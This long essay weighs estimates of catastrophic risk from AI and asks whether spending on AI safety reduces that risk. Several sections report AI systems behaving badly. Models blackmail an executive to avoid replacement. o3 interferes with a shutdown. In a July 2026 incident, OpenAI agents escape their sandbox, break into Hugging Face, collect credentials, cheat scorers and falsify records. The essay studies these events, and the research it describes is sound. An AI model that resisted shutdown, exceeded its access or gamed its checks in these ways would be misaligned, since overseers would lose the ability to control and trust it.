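In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish on AI, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered it, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

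AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), in the Hungarian press, reports that the median for the same question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Across three versions of the question, 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, and 26% gave at least 25%.

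These figures cover more than misaligned AI. A researcher who expects a dictator to use obedient AI to enslave everyone could also give a high probability. The main question sets no time limit, so its results are hard to compare with Ord's estimate for one century.

The wording also affects the answers. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), some researchers instead estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause such a catastrophe. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than one caused by AI in general, so at least one of the medians is a poor guide to the risk.

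Forecast dates also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the date was 2098.

People who work at the leading companies publish less than they used to, so the survey probably includes too few of them. Some have given much higher estimates in public. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts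 the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These researchers may know things that outsiders don't, but worried people are more likely to speak up. Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, which found participants through its own contacts. Palisade says the sample is not representative, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Selection can have a large effect. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the risk at between 40% and 60% before the event started.

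### Why specialists and superforecasters disagreed

Superforecasters are people who have predicted short-term events unusually accurately. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which they and specialists discussed threats to humanity. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped discussion and cash prizes would bring the two groups to similar estimates. The groups' estimates still differed on most risks.

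The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives some reasons why extinction would be less likely than mass death: people live all over the world, depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and some might adapt after governments and economies collapsed.

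The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The sceptics started from the fact that threats to a whole species are rare, expected AI to develop more slowly, and thought people would respond to early failures. The worried group thought past experience was a poor guide to the risk from a new kind of agent more intelligent than humans. The groups disagreed mainly about the longer term, so they did not expect events before 2030 to bring their views much closer together.

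AI has since progressed faster than both groups expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. This weakens the sceptics' case, which relied partly on slow progress. It does little to confirm the specialists' estimates of extinction, because someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still be wrong about what it will do. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025, it found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and how much existential risk they expected.

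### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them to estimate the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive would die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two possible futures.

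| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A person who gives rapid progress a one in four chance, and treats every other case as slow progress, would estimate a 4% chance of catastrophe by 2100 (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). This estimate would include deaths from terrorists using AI but leave out a takeover in which most people survived.

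Some surveys have more alarming results because they cover smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage.

Surveys give a reason to take the risk seriously, but not a reliable estimate of its probability. In most of the broader samples, the median estimate for some very severe outcome is between about 1% and 10%, and none of these estimates is for an AI takeover alone.

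### Thorstad on runaway self-improvement

Some of the most pessimistic forecasts assume that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it far surpasses humans. Thorstad disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The disagreement is about whether AI will speed up research enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research. If the next generation is 1.5 times as hard to build as the last, it will take three quarters as long, and progress will accelerate. If it is three times as hard, it will take 1.5 times as long, and progress will slow down even though the researchers are better.

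Thorstad thinks the growing difficulty of improving AI will usually outweigh AI systems' growing ability to improve themselves. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. AI research also needs experiments, chips and electricity, which more intelligent software cannot instantly provide. In several fields, enormous increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance.

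AI can already help to improve AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine proposes and tests changes to its own code, and some of these make it better at finding further changes. But *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points out that such results alone do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Fast progress in recent years is not enough to show this either, because companies have also greatly increased their spending on chips and researchers, and we would need to know how much of the progress came from AI itself.

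Even if Thorstad is right, AI could still become dangerous, because the systems that worry Carlsmith could arrive gradually. But slower progress would give people more time to notice and correct failures. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certain disaster more than it weakens Carlsmith's estimate.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses need time to reorganise their work and will not trust AI with important decisions until it has proved reliable. They also argue that an AI can be very capable without having much power, since people decide what it may control.

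Some skeptics consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative. They argue that a system would have to behave well enough in many smaller jobs to earn control over something vital, and then fail disastrously. They add that people could limit it with familiar methods, such as restricting its access, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs.

Businesses and governments have handed tasks to AI faster than one might expect from this account. The L.A. Times reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, now answer emails, make sales calls and negotiate contracts. Governments have also intervened, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect with a dangerous technology. In June 2026, the United States suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. The strength of their argument now depends mainly on whether companies use the controls, and OpenAI's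 experience in July provides evidence on both sides.

### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, has long argued that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, and he thinks real planning requires a model of how the physical world works. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. In his view, humans have that desire because they evolved to compete for status, and engineers can give machines other goals.

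One of LeCun's arguments concerns errors. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each word, and a mistake can never be repaired, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

At a 1% error rate per word, the model would get through 100 words without an error 37% of the time, but 1,000 words only about once in 23,000 attempts.

Current systems can often fix their mistakes by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 kept working for days and combined several previously unknown software flaws. Their attack is hard to reconcile with the claim that systems built on language models cannot carry out long plans. LeCun could still be right that these systems understand the physical world poorly, which would make it harder for them to run factories or defeat an army. But his point about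 the desire to dominate does not rebut the argument that a system may seek power simply because power helps it complete a task.

### Experiments on deception and disobedience

Researchers have tested whether current models will deceive people or disobey them. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

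In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, found that training a version of o3 to reason about rules against deception cut its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. Covert actions include hiding relevant information and secretly breaking a rule.

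Critics object that the scenarios were contrived. Anthropic's scenario left the model few ways to avoid replacement other than blackmail, and placed evidence of an affair where the model was sure to find it. In Palisade's test, o3 may have treated finishing the maths problems as more important than a conflicting instruction. People who interpret these results as self-preservation may be misreading confusion about priorities.

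The models may also have recognised the tests as artificial, which could skew the results in either direction. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If models behave better when they detect a test, low rates of misconduct in tests are less reassuring. OpenAI and Apollo's training also made the model mention tests more often, which may explain part of its improvement.

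The high rates come from situations built to provoke these models, so they do not show how often models misbehave in ordinary use or whether any model has a lasting goal of its own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An event outside the laboratory in July 2026 answered part of the objection. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as separate agents and did not intend them to communicate or reach the internet, but they found ways to do both and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

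METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two researchers from the non-profit, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on another company, though nobody had told them to.

The agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among these. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but wrote that an automated scorer might check how they had obtained them. Most joined the attack to learn how the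 scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Several details support the worry about misaligned AI. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, or even unethical, and then joined it. Of 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and other means of access that might help the group. This resembles the prediction that AI systems will seek resources useful for many goals, although the agents' goal here was only a test score.

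The agents also tried to falsify their records. METR found false entries in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them small and obvious trials. The agents' written reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the scorer. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

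None of this shows a drive to take over. The agents' plans centred on passing the test, and METR found no sign that they shared an aim to control people or keep power afterwards. Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the others, which a system determined to preserve itself would be unlikely to do. Others refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

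METR's evidence has limits, though. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July, and relied heavily on AI tools to read the enormous records. They could not run the main model themselves. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which matters most for estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

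OpenAI had left many of its usual safeguards off during the tests. When it later added the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, attempts to break into computer systems fell more than 100-fold in some tests. OpenAI also found that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary controls can work. But OpenAI had not turned this monitoring on. Although one team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, the company did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

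The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that agents at Anthropic had also escaped restricted environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Together, these incidents are strong evidence that companies cannot yet reliably keep capable agents within their instructions, but much weaker evidence about whether a future system would try to seize power and succeed.

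### Why developers rate the current risk as low

Companies have nevertheless given some of their models low ratings for misalignment risk. In 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low, though not completely negligible, risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 a similar rating in February 2026. Anthropic argued that these models probably had no consistent dangerous goals and that people would probably notice serious sabotage. It has a commercial interest in rating its models as low-risk, and it made both judgments before the attack on Hugging Face.

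The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with the support of over 30 countries, also appeared before the attack. It concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently, but were improving at relevant skills such as working on their own. It found that experts disagreed widely about how likely a permanent loss of control was, and warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use.

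A low risk rating for today's models is compatible with a high estimate for the century. If the risk were 0.1% this year and doubled every year, the total after seven years would be about 12%. If it stayed at 0.1% a year, the total would be only 0.7%. Longtermists and sceptics can therefore agree about current systems but disagree about the long-term risk, because they expect different things from later systems.

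### What should change someone's estimate

New evidence should move an estimate only if it is more likely in a world heading for an AI takeover than in one that is not. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if a takeover is coming ÷ its probability if not)

Someone who puts the risk at 5% gives it odds of 1 to 19. If she thinks the Hugging Face attack was twice as likely in a world heading for a takeover as in one that isn't, her odds become 2 to 19, and her estimate rises to about 10%. If she already expected agents to cheat in this way whether or not a takeover was coming, the attack should not change her estimate.

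Agents that secretly pursued the same goal across unrelated tasks would be much more worrying, especially if they tried to keep running after their work was over. If she thought this behaviour was ten times as likely in a world heading for a takeover as in one that wasn't, her estimate would rise from 5% to about 34%. A serious break-in with all the normal safeguards running should also raise it, since it would undermine the main reassuring finding from July. Good evidence that AI was speeding up its own development faster than the remaining problems were getting harder should raise it too, because people would have less time to learn from mistakes.

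Her estimate should fall if more capable models break their instructions less often, provided they can't tell when researchers are testing them. It should fall further if independent investigators can fully examine any serious incident, including the model responsible, and keep finding ordinary causes that developers then fix. A long slowdown in AI progress would count against a catastrophe soon, but less against one later in the century. Another year without a takeover should lower her estimate only slightly if she never expected one that early.

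## Whether spending on AI safety lowers the risk

A high chance of catastrophe is a reason to fund AI safety work only if the work makes the catastrophe less likely. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, but they had no hard data for that figure. Some philosophers question whether anyone can even tell if a gift makes the future better or worse overall.

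### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) uses the case of a man helping an old woman across the road to show that the effects of an action do not fade over time, since they change the identities of more people in each generation. For the rest of the day, the man and the woman arrive everywhere at slightly different times than they otherwise would have, and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. Whatever that child goes on to do is then partly a result of the man's help.

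The effects are also very unlikely to cancel out. If the man's help has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average. That could easily outweigh the benefit of crossing the road safely.

Greaves still thinks the man can ignore all this. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past leads to one. In such cases of "simple cluelessness", the man should give the two stories the same probability, so they make no difference to the expected value of helping.

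Cluelessness is complex when there are real reasons to expect each of two actions to have better long-run effects than the other, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Greaves's example is bed nets. Saving children may increase the population, although parents who expect their children to survive may also have fewer. A larger population might produce more inventions or do more damage to the environment. Foreign money for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments are not symmetrical, so a donor has no reason to treat them as equally strong.

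*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Greaves, however, doubts that the problem is so serious, because choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure as choosing a charity, and most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed.

### Whether anyone can rank charities by their total effects

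The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that an impartial donor may have no reason to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets:

1. Almost all the difference in expected value between two gifts comes from their possible effects on the far future.
2. The evidence about those effects is too weak to support one precise set of probabilities, so a reasonable donor should consider a range of them.
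3. A donor may choose any option unless another has a higher expected value on every set of probabilities in the range. Philosophers call this the maximality rule.
4. On some reasonable probabilities, granting wishes does more good than buying nets.
5. So the donor may choose either charity.

Suppose $1 million spent on nets saves 200 children. The donor thinks it might also lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 trillion, or raise it by the same amount. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, that change means an expected 1,000 lives saved or lost, so the expected total ranges from 1,200 lives saved to 800 lost. If granting wishes has no effect on extinction, nets are clearly better only if the donor can rule out that they raise the risk by more than 1 in 50 trillion, and nobody has evidence that precise.

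Mogensen does not think donors should stop buying nets. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings are right, but he knows of no convincing theory that both supports them and takes the uncertainty seriously.

One reply is that the maximality rule is wrong. Someone might be offered two bets on an event whose probability is very unclear. The first pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, yet the rule can permit refusing each one. Mogensen accepts that this is a drawback but finds faults in the alternatives too. For example, judging each option by the worst estimate of its expected value would require extreme pessimism.

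Another alternative permits an option only if it is best on at least one set of probabilities. This might rule out the wish charity, because if nets did harm by increasing the population, family planning should do more good than either nets or wishes. But Mogensen points out that a donor would still need to find a family planning programme that works and has no serious side effects.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, argues that a donor can act on people's best guesses about long-run effects if those guesses are even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, replies that nobody has shown that they are. Forecasting next year's events well is only weak evidence that someone can predict a donation's effects over millions of years. He also thinks the most important possibilities may be ones that nobody has thought of. He concludes that people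 cannot use total effects to justify preferring any action to another, although honesty and compassion can still guide them.

Other philosophers reply that saving lives is obviously better than granting wishes, so any argument otherwise must contain a mistake. This is persuasive as a claim about what to do, but less so as a claim about total consequences, because the obvious difference is in the near-term effects.

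*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops rules for setting aside the consequences that leave a donor clueless about which option is better and deciding by the rest. Under these rules, paying for bed nets is better than paying to grant wishes because the nets' effect on malaria is clear. The donor has to give up the idea that every consequence should count in the decision, however remote.

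### Whether the problem is worse for AI work

Mogensen doubts that work on AI or other long-term risks avoids the problem. Nobody will be able to observe whether an attempt to improve the next million years succeeded, and intuitive guesses about what works have a poor record in areas where researchers can check them.

DiGiovanni separates doubt about how good one possible future is compared with another from doubt about whether AI work makes the better one more likely. In his model of an AI safety project, the project does good on some reasonable estimates and harm on others.

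If donors judge every gift by its total effects, uncertainty about the far future also weakens the case for bed nets. The long-run effects of nets are side effects, and there are reasons to expect both good and bad ones. AI safety work is at least directly intended to produce a large long-run benefit. A critic who says that nobody can predict the far future cannot then claim that nets have the best total effects.

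If the donor sets aside unclear consequences, the case for AI work weakens more than the case for bed nets, because nets bring their benefit within a few years. The donor need not ignore AI risk completely, since a catastrophe in the next few decades could kill the children whom the nets had saved. But safety work could also raise the risk within that period by helping companies build powerful AI sooner. The results of earlier spending give some evidence about whether safety work lowers the risk more than it raises it.

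### What early grants built

Open Philanthropy's early AI safety grants paid mainly for training and young research centres. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists some of the results:

- MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.
- BlueDot Impact has trained more than 4,500 people through online courses. Some now work at the United Nations, the UK's AI Safety Institute and major AI companies.
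- Researchers at Stanford created Cybench, which companies and governments use to test models' hacking abilities before release.
- Epoch AI publishes data on trends in AI that governments and newspapers use.
- Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which means designing safeguards that still work if a model is trying to defeat them. The UK AI Security Institute now works on this too.

Redwood's chief scientist also helped investigate July's attack on Hugging Face. Without a field of outside researchers, the public would have had to rely more on OpenAI's own account.

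These achievements show that money can create a field, but the list comes from the funder and mostly describes training people and producing tools. GiveWell reduces its estimates when other donors would have paid for a programme anyway, and a similar adjustment should apply here. If half of the MATS alumni in AI safety would have entered the field without the programme, MATS deserves credit for only the other half. Even after that adjustment, nobody knows how much each researcher lowers the risk of a takeover.

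### How the same work could have done harm

Effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they wanted people who understood the dangers to control AI's development. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI a grant. The Economist leader republished by the Hindustan Times argues that starting these companies probably sped up AI's progress by increasing competition.

Speeding up AI development can cancel out a lot of safety work. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 10% and another year of preparation would reduce it by 0.3 percentage points. If a new company brings powerful AI forward by a year, its safety research has to prevent about 3% of takeovers to make up for the lost time. That is three times the share that Greaves and MacAskill expect $1 billion of well-chosen spending to prevent.

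The founders argue that someone else would have built powerful AI anyway. Google was already doing advanced AI research before OpenAI existed. If a new company hardly changes when powerful AI arrives, it may be better to have cautious people among the leading developers, where they can test the most capable systems and press competitors to adopt safeguards. Anthropic has published evidence of its own models' misbehaviour, and its chief executive has called for slower development.

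This defence depends on how much the companies changed the race, which nobody can observe, and on cautious founders staying cautious under commercial pressure. OpenAI was concerned about safety early on, but it still ran the July tests with its monitoring system switched off.

Alignment research can speed up AI in another way, because a method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, which made chatbots much more useful. Better products bring in customers and investors, whose money pays for stronger models.

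Supporters reply that researchers learn more from capable systems than from weak ones. Coefficient Giving says that better models had made safety experiments more productive by early 2025. Its main difficulty had shifted from a lack of useful research ideas to a shortage of money and skilled people. This is a good reason to experiment on existing models but a weaker reason to help build them sooner, because researchers could have learned the same things a few years later.

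Some grants carry less of this danger than others. A test for hacking ability or an independent investigation does little to make a chatbot more attractive to customers. Training programmes are harder to judge because their alumni include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who might prevent a disaster or might help their company release a stronger model sooner. The evidence for funding outside evaluators and work on control is therefore stronger than the evidence for founding another AI company.

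### What researchers can measure

Researchers can measure whether a technique improves an existing model's behaviour. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 against deception, which cut its covert actions by 97%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that such techniques reduce the risk of takeover by a similar amount. The reduction also depends on how much of the risk comes from that kind of misbehaviour, whether the technique works on much more capable models, and whether companies use it:

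reduction in takeover risk = share of the risk from this problem × chance the technique works on stronger models × chance companies use it × measured improvement

The experiment measured only the 97% improvement in tests. Suppose the problem accounts for 30% of the risk, the technique has a 20% chance of working on stronger models, and companies have a 50% chance of using it. The technique then removes 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 3%, of the risk. If its chance of working on stronger models is only 2%, it removes about 0.3%.

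Even the measured improvement may be overstated if the model recognised that it was being tested. Repeating the experiments on each new generation of models would give better evidence, because researchers would have more reason to trust a technique that kept working as models became more capable and better at detecting tests. They still could not observe in advance how it would perform on the first system able to defeat its makers.

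### A billion dollars a year

AI safety is much less neglected than when most of the arguments for funding it appeared. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The foundation is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Its largest grant for AI safety so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

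Funding for AI safety may grow as AI creates more billionaires, since the effective altruists among them are likely to give away billions of dollars. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new donations but does not know how large it will be or when it will come. If much of the money comes from shareholders in AI companies, some donors will have a financial interest in those companies' growth, which could make it awkward for them to fund groups that want to slow the companies down.

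The usual test of neglectedness implies that a dollar added to $1 billion of AI safety spending does about a sixth as much good as one added to $168 million. That matters little to someone who thinks AI work does thousands of times as much good as global health work, but more to someone who counts only people alive today. For the second person, Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about spending makes AI work about four times as good as malaria nets if the risk of extinction from AI is 1%. If that estimate was right in 2024, a sixfold fall in the good done per dollar would now put nets ahead.

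The fall may be smaller, because there are now more organisations that can use money well, and there are capable models to study. AI safety also still receives much less money than some other causes. In 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that donors had spent about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety, roughly $9–15 billion a year. Even if climate funding has not grown since, it is at least nine times what the foundation expects to commit to AI safety this year.

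The value of a dollar also depends on who gives it. Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that it could usually direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of its main funder, Good Ventures. Some policy groups do better with money from people who share their politics or live in their region. Many organisations also want most of their money to come from sources other than Good Ventures, so a dollar from a new donor may allow them to accept another from Good Ventures. These reasons are plausible, but Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit donors when it made the estimate, which also predates this year's growth.

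### Why funders say people are the limit

Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by staff time. Its staff judge applications and increasingly look for people to found new organisations. Finding founders takes far more work per dollar at first than renewing a grant, although a new organisation may be able to use much more money later. The foundation also competes for staff with AI companies that can pay millions of dollars a year.

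AI safety research organisations face a shortage of qualified researchers. If only 100 people can do a certain kind of research, doubling the budget may just double their pay. Higher pay helps if it persuades more people to learn the work or leave jobs building more powerful AI. Money can also buy the computing power researchers need for larger experiments.

Although the foundation has too few staff, it can give more to groups it already trusts, and it has begun to do so. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. But it does not think every group should grow, and some groups do not want to depend on one funder.

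Coefficient Giving has also made faster decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute. Speed is valuable if powerful AI is only a few years away, since new organisations need time to hire and plan. But faster decisions leave less time to ask whether a project might backfire, and well-meant projects in this field may already have increased the risk.

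A donor who expects much more money to go to AI safety should give soon. If a promising group would find another funder in 2028, a gift in 2026 pays for two extra years of work, while a gift in 2028 may only replace money the group would have received anyway. Someone with the right skills may do more good by working in the field than by donating to it.

### What 0.01 percentage points cost

Published arguments imply very different prices for reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The prices below come from scaling the figures each writer used.

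| Writer | Implied cost of a 0.01-point reduction | Judgment behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Under $3 billion | $30 million can do much better than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse |
| Greaves and MacAskill | At most $10 billion | $1 billion prevents at least 1% of AI catastrophes, which have at least a 0.1% chance of happening |
| Shulman and Thornley | Under $40 billion | Their measures would prevent a disaster in at least one of a thousand worlds that fit the evidence |
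| Jones | About $800 billion | Spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and a year's American GDP would remove half of that |
| Tarsney | $5 quadrillion | If all of humanity worked on survival for 1,000 years, its chance of surviving them would rise by at least one point |

The writers are pricing different things. Shulman and Thornley include pandemics and nuclear war, and count disasters that kill at least five billion people. Tarsney covers all threats to humanity's survival and chose a deliberately pessimistic figure, so his price is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. Jones asked how much a whole country should spend, and the first projects a careful donor funds may be much cheaper than his model implies.

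The price also depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, as Ord estimates, instead of 0.1%, Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about spending implies a price of $100 million. Disagreement about the danger can therefore change the price a hundredfold, even among people who agree about what spending can achieve. None of the writers calculated a price from an observed fall in risk.

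If global health work saves a life for $5,000 and only people alive today count, AI work is the better choice when lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points costs less than about $4 billion. That limit rises to about $30 billion if humanity will always face a total risk of 1 in 6 per century, and to $50 trillion if 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake. Alexander's guess is below all three limits, and Tarsney's pessimistic figure is above them all. Greaves and MacAskill's price of $10 billion is above only the first, but a true cost more than three times as high would exceed the second too.
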